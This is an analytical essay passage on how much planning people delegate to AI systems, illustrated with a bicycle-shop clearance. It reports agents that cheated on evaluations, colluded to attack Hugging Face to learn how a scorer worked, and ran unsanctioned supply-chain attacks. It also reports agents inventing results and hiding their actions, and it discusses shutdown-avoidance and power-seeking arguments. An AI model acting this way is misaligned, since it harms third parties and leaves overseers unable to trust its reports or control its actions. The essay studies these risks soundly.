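Advertising software makes one kind of plan, but people use a general system such as Claude for all kinds of work, so Anthropic has to infer from their conversations how much they delegate. Its Economic Index separates automation, in which the user mostly leaves Claude to do a task, from augmentation, in which the user works through the task with Claude or tries to learn from it.

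In the September 2025 edition, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months, and automation was slightly more common than augmentation. But by November 2025, which the next edition covers (Anthropic, 2026), augmentation was more common again.

Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In the September edition, 77% of this use was automation. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports the same contrast in the November data, which covered a million consumer conversations and a million requests from businesses. This doesn't necessarily mean that businesses hand over more of the plan, because an automated request is often just an instruction with no discussion afterward. A company that sends Claude 10,000 invoices and asks for the total on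 each has delegated every task completely, but it decided in advance what to do with the invoices.

Users who keep some of the plan seem to get better results on long work. According to iAfrica, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person several hours, but did better on them when users broke them into steps and corrected it along the way. These users may also be more skilled or choose more suitable tasks, so the steps may not explain all of the difference. In some jobs, people hand over the planning itself. Anthropic's analysis suggests that travel agents could lose complex planning to Claude and keep more routine transactions, while property managers could lose routine administration and keep the work that needs judgement.

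A later edition found more collaboration on tasks associated with higher-wage occupations, where people tended to stay involved throughout, according to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. It also included a survey of 9,700 Claude users, in which the people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their job security and pay. Delegating may have made them optimistic, but people who feel secure in their jobs may also be more willing to delegate.

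### Approving each step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks more closely at Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code can read and change files and run commands, and by default it asks the user to approve each action. A user who trusts it can turn on full auto-approve so that it continues without asking.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. But more experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners check every action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in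 when something goes wrong.

The comparison probably overstates how much experience changes people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so users who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

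We also can't tell from auto-approve who made the plan. One programmer might write a page of exact instructions and let Claude carry them out unsupervised, while another asks it to find out why a program is slow and approves each command before it runs. The second programmer has handed over more of the planning, even though Claude has less freedom to act.

The reasons Claude stops are better evidence on planning. When it stopped of its own accord, Claude most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches it had worked out (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude itself classified these cases, and its habit of asking partly reflects its training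 and features such as a mode for drafting a plan first.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to pursue an objective. But the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

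Anthropic concludes that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. Its own staff's experience offers some support. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares the length of Claude Code's turns with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The overhang may not be wasted autonomy, since a customer who knows that the system fails half the time on five-hour tasks has good reason to check on it before the end.

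In other companies' software, Anthropic can see individual actions but not whole sessions. It estimated that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not. People may approve a smaller share of actions on complex tasks simply because those tasks require so many.

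Some of the most autonomous actions involved almost no strategy. On a ten-point scale of how independently the system was acting, sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, almost the same as trading cryptocurrency for profit (7.7), although a reminder program only has to read a calendar. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a user can often check the result by running it. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking takes more effort.

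### AI companies' own research

AI companies have the best access to these systems, and their staff know how to use them. If handing over the plan is already worthwhile anywhere, it should be worthwhile in their own research.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, to let the public see how far AI is building its own successors (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work, and none of the areas Anthropic measured has reached AL5.

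The upper levels differ in how much a person directs the work, and the bicycle clearance shows what each might look like:

| Level | What the AI does | In the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Writes and posts the adverts as the owner directs each stage |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from start to finish, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | Runs the clearance after she asks for one, while she watches |
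| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what work it needs, tests a solution and puts it into use | Notices that there are too many bicycles and clears them without being asked |

The description of AL5, from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, shows that at AL4 a person still notices the problem and decides that it is worth solving. A high-level prompt could be an objective, such as making a training run cheaper, or an instruction to build a particular tool. Both could count as work that Claude leads, so the 26% is not the share of research in which Claude chose the approach.

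Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other internal records. A model could give too much credit to a confident account of what an agent did, and it has no access to decisions that researchers made in conversation and didn't write down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists. The rise since February is too large for a modest error to erase, though a change in what staff write down could account for some of it. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

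About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so people can't approve each action. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor looks for problems afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Anthropic's employees have given up step-by-step approval on a scale that few other firms could match, but they still decide what most of the agents are for.

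In the same month, OpenAI met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, according to its own measurements (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The intern is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and they have the final say on whether a system is expanded, halted or released.

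OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks its agents had completed successfully. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Most of these successes therefore involved more than stating an objective and coming back for the result. An intervention could be a small correction or a completely new approach, so the figure doesn't show how often a person had to fix the plan.

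OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from choosing what to work on, through design, coding and experiments, to reporting the findings. Output grew at every stage between January and August. The growth was especially noticeable in technical help and the monitoring of experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

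That fraction measures the amount of text, and a plan can be very short. The bicycle shop owner needs one sentence to choose a clearance weekend over an online marketplace, but her system might write thousands of words of adverts for either plan. An agent could therefore shape a research project with a few suggestions that barely change OpenAI's count. The statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence, although a researcher who picks from an agent's shortlist may feel that she made the decision alone.

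People's attention has become scarce at OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything these agents wrote would take even the non-technical staff half their working week.

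Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same research that the agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If they never had to wait and always had more to do, they could do five times as much in the same session. However, an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so a user may reasonably start four agents and let three of them wait. A session may also stay open for hours after the user has everything she needs.

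Employees have responded by staying involved and organising the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as setting up and supervising agents, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise. One would expect this if people are still deciding what to do and handing over more of the rest.

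### Other firms

Most firms are further behind. In November 2025, McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2025* that 23% of survey respondents worked for organisations that were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and 39% said AI had had at least some effect on their organisation's earnings.

The earnings figure covers every use of AI, so it is weak evidence about agents. It measures how many companies see an effect, not how large the effect is. New software also costs money before it saves any. The survey can't show whether letting agents make the plan would help more, since a company can deploy thousands of agents that all follow a procedure its managers wrote.

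Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, gives some idea of what successful companies did. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Deciding who should do what after that change is also high-level planning, and in these accounts the employers did it. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so the interviews can't show how common such successes are.

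### Charging for results

Sellers have a reason to offer systems that take on more of the plan, even if buyers are cautious. For most business software, sellers charge a monthly fee per user. If an AI system does the work of half those users, the seller loses half its fees.

Suppose a company has 20 customer service staff who answer 16,000 enquiries a month. Each month, their software costs $100 per person, or $2,000, and their wages come to $80,000, or $5 per enquiry. If an AI system resolves half of the enquiries and the company needs only ten people, a seller that charges per person now gets $1,000, while a seller that charges $0.99 for each enquiry resolved gets $7,920. The company saves up to $40,000 in wages, though probably less, because the system will have resolved the easier enquiries and left the harder ones to staff.

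The venture capital firm Sequoia, which invests in such companies, made this argument to founders in *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024). Earlier software companies competed for what businesses spend on software, but a company that sells finished work can compete for what they spend on services, which is far more.

The $0.99 price comes from Intercom, a customer service software company, which began charging it in 2023 for each enquiry that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. An enquiry counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, or leaves without asking for more help. The second condition makes the contract workable, since few people say that they are satisfied, but it also means that Intercom's clients pay for some customers who gave up. Zendesk, a competitor, announced in 2024 that it would also charge per resolution for its AI agents.

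Under such a contract, the seller bears the cost of a failed attempt, so it has a reason to let the system try whatever approach works. But the outcome is a small one, and the buyer hands over only the choice of how to answer a customer. The buyer has already decided how to run customer service, including whether to use chat, what refunds to give and when a person should take over.

Some sellers have stayed closer to charging for work than for results. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. In 2025 it added a price of $0.10 for each action an agent takes, such as updating a record. A price per action suits a buyer who wants to specify the procedure, and the seller gets paid even if the procedure is bad.

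Larger outcomes are harder to put in a contract because they depend on things the seller doesn't control. A seller might charge the bicycle shop owner $15 for each bicycle its system sells. If she priced the bicycles at $400 while rival shops were asking $240, the seller would earn nothing, even if its system ran the campaign well. The seller would probably agree to those terms only if its system also set the price.

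## What does it cost the person who sets the objective?

A seller that earned $15 for every bicycle would want its system to set the price, and probably to write the adverts and choose the delivery terms. The shop owner would then have to tell the system what it mustn't do to make a sale. She has never had to write this down, because she has always run the clearance herself.

### Putting limits into words

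She wouldn't describe a steel frame as aluminium, phone customers at ten at night, or cancel the workshop's repair bookings to free staff for the sale. Her plan doesn't mention these limits. She applies each one when an idea would break it, and most never come up. A list of limits for an AI system has to be longer than one for herself, because the system may consider ideas that would never have occurred to her.

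If 40 limits could matter and the person setting the objective has a 95% chance of remembering each one, her chance of remembering them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average she will leave out two. An omission does no harm if the system's plan wouldn't have broken that limit anyway, but she has to write the list before she knows the plan.

Adding more rules also reduces the system's discretion, and *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that a delegate needs enough discretion as well as the right goals. A rule against discounts of more than 10% would stop the system from giving bicycles away, but it would also prevent it from selling the last 80 to a wholesaler on 28 March, which she would have done herself.

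She could instead trust the system to infer her limits. Grace is fairly optimistic about this. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might lead to a future nobody would want. Grace replies that human faces are fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. People can likewise forget a limit when they write a list, but a system trained on a great deal of human writing depends less on the list.

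The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent system with that one aim. It suggested sensible research strategies, and when he asked about infecting everyone, it refused for the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the unstated limit. It is weaker evidence about what a system does after hours of failing to reach its objective, because a conversation doesn't test that.

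The system also can't infer from general knowledge a limit that applies only to one person. If the owner has promised her cousin, who runs the toy shop across the road, that she won't sell children's bicycles before Easter, the system can account for that only if she tells it.

Most of this work comes from handing over the plan, because an owner who gives one instruction at a time can wait to state a limit until it matters. A system can reduce the work by asking questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had language models interview people about what they wanted in tasks such as recommending articles. The answers were often more informative than prompts people wrote themselves, and people felt the interviews took less effort. The interviews also raised considerations people hadn't thought of beforehand.

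### Finding out what one wants

An interview can only collect preferences that the owner has or can form on the spot. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials often form their preferences later, while they compare policies. In what he called the root method, an official first clarifies his values and then looks for the policy that serves them best. Lindblom thought that in practice officials use the branch method, in which choosing goals and analysing actions are "closely intertwined", as the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarises it.

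Lindblom gives the example of an official who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. He wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes and avoid friction with the neighbourhoods that receive them. Asking him which of these matters most doesn't help, because his answer depends on how much of one he would have to give up for how much of another. But he can say whether he prefers a particular plan that takes a month longer and causes less friction, and he works out what he values by choosing between such plans.

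The bicycle shop owner might sincerely say that she wants as much money as possible. Then she compares a plan that brings in $104,000 but closes the workshop for two weekends with one that brings in $101,000 and keeps it open. She picks the second and realizes that she would give up at least $3,000 to avoid turning away her regular customers. If the system had chosen for her, it would have correctly followed her stated objective by carrying out the first plan, and she would have learned what she wanted only after customers complained.

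She misses this discovery because she doesn't see the alternatives, so a human manager who ran the clearance and reported only the takings would deprive her of it too. The loss shrinks with repetition, since by her third clearance she will know what the workshop is worth to her. Lindblom was writing about public policy, where there are more aims and the parties disagree, so his point should matter more there than in a shop with one owner.

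### What a wider search turns up

Suppose the owner writes only "as much money as possible by the end of March." The system could offer a lifetime warranty with free repairs for an extra $20. If all 500 buyers accept, the shop takes another $10,000 in March. If each bicycle then needs $40 of work a year, the shop owes $20,000 of repairs every year, starting in April. A misleading advert could also raise March's income, because the refunds would come later.

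*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Russell as saying that one of the most common errors in writing objectives is leaving out something one cares about. The error may stay hidden while the system considers only a few ordinary plans. Suppose that one plan in every 200 is a trick of this kind, and that any trick brings in more money in March than any honest plan. A system that considers ten plans at random has about a 5% chance of finding a trick. A system that considers 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%, and it will use a trick if it finds one, because it picks the plan that brings in the most money. The owner paid for this wider search, and it would have helped her if the objective had been right.

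*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of them all. She gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot keeps improving its score on those for as long as it can.

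Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so each further point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. The designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration, the results look like this:

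| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because a large gain in revenue outweighs a small loss of diversity. Halfway through, the site is as good as it can be. After that, the same behaviour makes it worse, and the site ends up less valuable than it was at the start, even though the system's score has risen throughout.

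In the table no attribute can fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the value to the person below any given level. Their result requires that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because the tenth point of revenue is then worth less than the first or is harder to get. The robot must also maximise its score. A system that stopped partway would have served the designers perfectly, which supports Grace's suspicion that customers will not want systems as close as possible to the utility maximiser.

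The bicycle clearance doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because it ends on a fixed date with at most 500 bicycles sold, so the owner's losses can't grow without limit. But promised repairs and a lost reputation could easily cost her more than a good March brings in.

Real systems show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models, or proxies, to imitate its scores. A language model's answers were then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a while and then fell. Larger proxies with more training data delayed the fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other proposals for containing bad objectives by limiting how hard a system optimises.

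Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies of their own. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard to build because the robot has to leave alone things nobody has listed. It can also prevent any improvement, as it would have in the website example, where the whole budget was already in use and revenue could rise only if something else fell.

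The other remedy is for the person to watch the results and change the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that this isn't enough by itself, because if the robot might sacrifice an enormous amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, and reduces an attribute the objective doesn't mention only to free resources for one that it does. The person should then name the attributes for which a little more of the budget would currently add the most value. At the start of the example those are revenue and engagement. When all four attributes stand at 5, a little more of any one would add the same value, so she stops.

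The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast the owner can react, and doesn't stop her from changing its objective. If she revises the objective every evening and the system can sell all 500 warranties in an afternoon, her revision will come too late.

Misspecification can affect any system that searches for a high score, including one that plans very little. A program that only writes adverts and keeps whichever version gets the most clicks may learn to exaggerate, but it can do harm only through the adverts. A system that controls the whole clearance can also use the warranties, the staff and the shop's credit with suppliers, so the same omission in its objective puts more of the business at risk.

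### Subgoals

A system that plans will often pursue things only because they help with its objective. These instrumental subgoals can be welcome. A system told to sell bicycles, for example, needs an advertising budget, access to the stock list and information about rival shops' prices. But the shop's owner has a problem if the system also seeks access to her staff's private emails.

Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources and continued operation, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them as subgoals. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In the argument for catastrophe, it explains why systems with harmless-sounding objectives might try to take power from people.

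Thorstad objects that the thesis confuses the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Whether an agent pursues something depends on everything it values, not just on whether it is useful for one goal. Most people want some money but very few want to rule the world, and the argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

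Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either be switched off for good or enter a room with two positions, and it can stay in either position forever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and a position in the room has it in the other four. An agent that cares about the long run therefore avoids being switched off in most cases, because the room contains more of the possible end states. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind, and conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

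Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which ten harmless states replace the single off state. In each, the agent counts a different flock of sheep and can never leave. By the same method of counting cases, a sheep state now has the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve. If this method is a sound guide to behaviour, designers could make most agents safe by adding enough sheep states. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would care no more about ten flocks than about one, it is also weak evidence about whether agents will resist being switched off. He adds that a real agent acts on the values it has. Nobody has shown that the way training produces those values resembles shuffling rewards at random.

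These are strong objections to the proof, although they don't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Grace adds that a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, the shop's system, whose objective expires on 31 March, has little reason to amass long-term power, though it still has reason to take whatever would help before then.

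The owner could lose money even if nothing like the catastrophic version of the thesis is true. Thorstad accepts that some misaligned goals will arise and escape detection, and a system that reads the staff's emails just once may cost her more than it made on the bicycles. In 2026, several organisations had evidence on whether systems do this sort of thing.

### Agents that went beyond their task

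When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules to improve the result. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
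|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, and believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. For a customer, the gap between the top and bottom rows means more checking. If she looks only at whether the tests passed, she may think the system can do 270-hour jobs. She has to look at how the system passed them to find out that many of those passes were worthless.

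The most serious incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running many agents on an ordinary cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked instead for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them.

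The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In Bostrom's terms, information about the scorer and help from the other agents were instrumental subgoals. Much of the effort was pointless, because the agents expected the scorer to examine how they had obtained their results, and METR understands that OpenAI had never put that check in place.

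The agents' reasoning also makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring. METR's investigators found agents that recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway, so knowing a limit does not ensure that a system will keep to it. But the incident falls far short of the catastrophic claim that Thorstad disputes, since the agents were trying to pass a test and mostly stopped when their runs ended.

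OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the incident and later paused some of its training. METR's investigators spent six days on its premises and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An owner who set an impossible objective, such as selling every bicycle for $240 when buyers will pay only $180, could expect a much smaller version of the same trouble and would have nobody to read the transcripts.

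The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulations to test whether OpenAI's models would attack targets without permission. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so these rates don't describe the product customers use. The models may also have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

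AISI then rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target that was out of scope. It had often asked permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A busy owner who replies "whatever you think best" should expect a system to treat that as approval too.

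OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of the launch, the security company Socket says OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be right, since the tests were different. If so, a developer who has stopped a model from crossing one kind of boundary can't assume that it will respect another.

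These tests all come from cybersecurity or programming, where the work often involves breaking into systems. Other reports are less specific. The Decoder describes a METR report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by inventing results or hiding what they had done. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks went normally. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour in its own routine testing and called it "possible, sustained, and new", but didn't claim that it was common.

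Customers are paying for the same ability that causes this trouble. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes a test in which AISI gave models one objective inside a simulated company network, without telling them how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in every completed run by doing their own research and inventing techniques, while Sol failed every time. The successor's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in AISI's setup also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Because the models had been assigned to attack the network, finding the mistake counted as good work. A shop's systems also contain mistakes, and the owner can't forbid an AI system from using ones she doesn't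 know about.

A system can go out of scope without controlling a whole strategy. METR had chosen the result for each of Sol's tasks, and Sol still cheated. But the system does need the freedom to choose its method and enough access to act on that choice, so a program that returns an answer and waits is much less likely to go out of scope. Spelling out the scope seems to have reduced the problem in AISI's simulations without solving it. AISI expects that developers may also need to isolate and monitor their models, and warns that both measures could become less reliable as models improve. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol's misconduct. If a later model shows much less misconduct, METR would worry that it has learned to avoid detection.

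### Predictability and skill

Even a system that stays in scope may do things its owner didn't expect. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. She offers this as minor, anecdotal evidence, and there are exceptions, such as founders and salespeople. But a mechanic in the bicycle shop who is deciding whether to order 200 inner tubes can plan around an assistant who always clears stock in the last week of March.

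It may be easier to predict what a capable planner will achieve than how it will do so. Yudkowsky has pointed out that someone watching a far stronger chess player can be confident she will win without knowing her next move, since anyone who could predict all her moves could play as well as she does. The owner may likewise trust the system to sell the bicycles without knowing which Saturday to expect a crowd.

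Trial runs only partly restore her confidence. If a system misbehaves as often as Astra did in AISI's first simulations, she has a 35% chance of seeing three clean runs in a row. At Sol's rate, she has an 82% chance of seeing three and about an even chance of seeing ten. She can do more by narrowing what the system may do, as with a cap on the sales manager's price. Narrower limits make the system easier to predict, but also make it less likely to find a plan she would have liked but didn't expect.

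This loss comes mainly from automating strategy, because a system that follows her plan is at least predictable to her. The best evidence for the loss of skill, by contrast, comes from tools that plan nothing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of the drop.

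Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. Those students did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

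This report counts spotting growths and solving equations as execution, so neither study measures what happens to people who stop making plans. Planning skills may suffer more, because people use them less often. The owner writes adverts every week but plans a clearance only once a year. If she hands three in a row to the system and it fails before the fourth, she will be planning her first in four years, with the stock already in the storeroom. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators have to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal running, but automation has removed most of their practice.

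But someone who does a task once a year, with slow and noisy feedback, may never have become very good at it, in which case she has less skill to lose. The hint-giving chatbot suggests the design of the system matters a great deal, though students have to practise anyway, whereas a shop owner in March only wants the bicycles sold.

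## Can a person keep the plan and still get most of the gain?

The shop owner would stay in practice if she kept planning the clearance herself, and an AI system could still do some of the thinking. It could draw up several plans for her to choose from, or forecast how well her own plan would work. Researchers have proposed several such arrangements, mostly because they consider them safer than giving an AI system an objective. The arrangements differ in what they leave for a person to decide.

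| Arrangement | What the owner still decides | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate services for separate jobs | What she wants, which services to use and whether to accept the results | The convenience of one system that handles everything |
| A choice of plans | Which plan to follow | The time she spends comparing them |
| One task a day | What the system should aim for each day | Plans that depend on the system looking further ahead |
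| Predictions only | What to do about them | Any action without her |

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. One service is developing new services, so the collection can grow until it covers everything a general agent could do.

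In the bicycle shop, one service might forecast demand, another draft plans for the clearance, a third check the drafts for legal problems, and a fourth place the adverts. This arrangement resembles Carlsmith's chief executive made of four programs. The owner can test each service separately. She can also get plans from two competing planners and have an independent critic look for faults in both. Drexler thinks such checks are harder to run on the parts of a single agent, which might have an incentive to deceive whoever is testing it.

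He also claims that general agents able to modify themselves "offer no compelling value". Customers pay for what an AI system does for them, and no single job requires every ability. When customers want something new, a largely automated development process can build a service for it. A general agent would need all the same abilities, plus the means to improve itself, and it would be harder to inspect. It would therefore add risk without doing anything for customers that services couldn't.

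His target is narrower than Grace's. He does not object to agents as products, as long as their abilities are stable and bounded. A system that ran the clearance until 31 March and then stopped would meet that condition, even though it would do all the strategising Grace has in mind. The owner could therefore accept his whole argument and still hand over the plan. His argument gives her a reason to avoid a system that goes on to open a second shop and rewrites its own code to run it better.

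Somebody also has to combine the services. If the owner does it, she still does much of the high-level work. If another service does it, which Drexler allows for, that service makes the plan. He acknowledges that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody meant to build.

He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepts that general agents may be easier to build than he thought, and that developers will probably build them. But he still knows of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than an equally capable group of task-focused systems.

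### Choosing from a menu

Drexler also gives the best argument for letting the system plan and the person choose, which is that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He accepts that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading within fractions of a second. Strategic decisions are usually less urgent, with higher stakes and less agreement about what counts as a good result. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep authority over strategy, and thinks they can do so without falling behind competitors.

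A strategy chosen slowly can also allow very fast responses. American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. The owner could likewise spend an evening in January choosing a plan that lets the system change prices every hour in March, within a range she has approved.

This partly answers the argument that a human planner delays everything else. In the earlier example, people needed 100 days for a project that machines could finish in five. If a person took half a day to choose between the machines' plans, the project would take 5.5 days and still be about 18 times as fast. It would take much longer if she had to check every step or if work kept stopping for new decisions.

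The menu doesn't have to rank the plans by a single score. Drexler suggests a test that economists call Pareto dominance, in which the system drops a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose it adds a third plan, C, to the two that the owner compared earlier:

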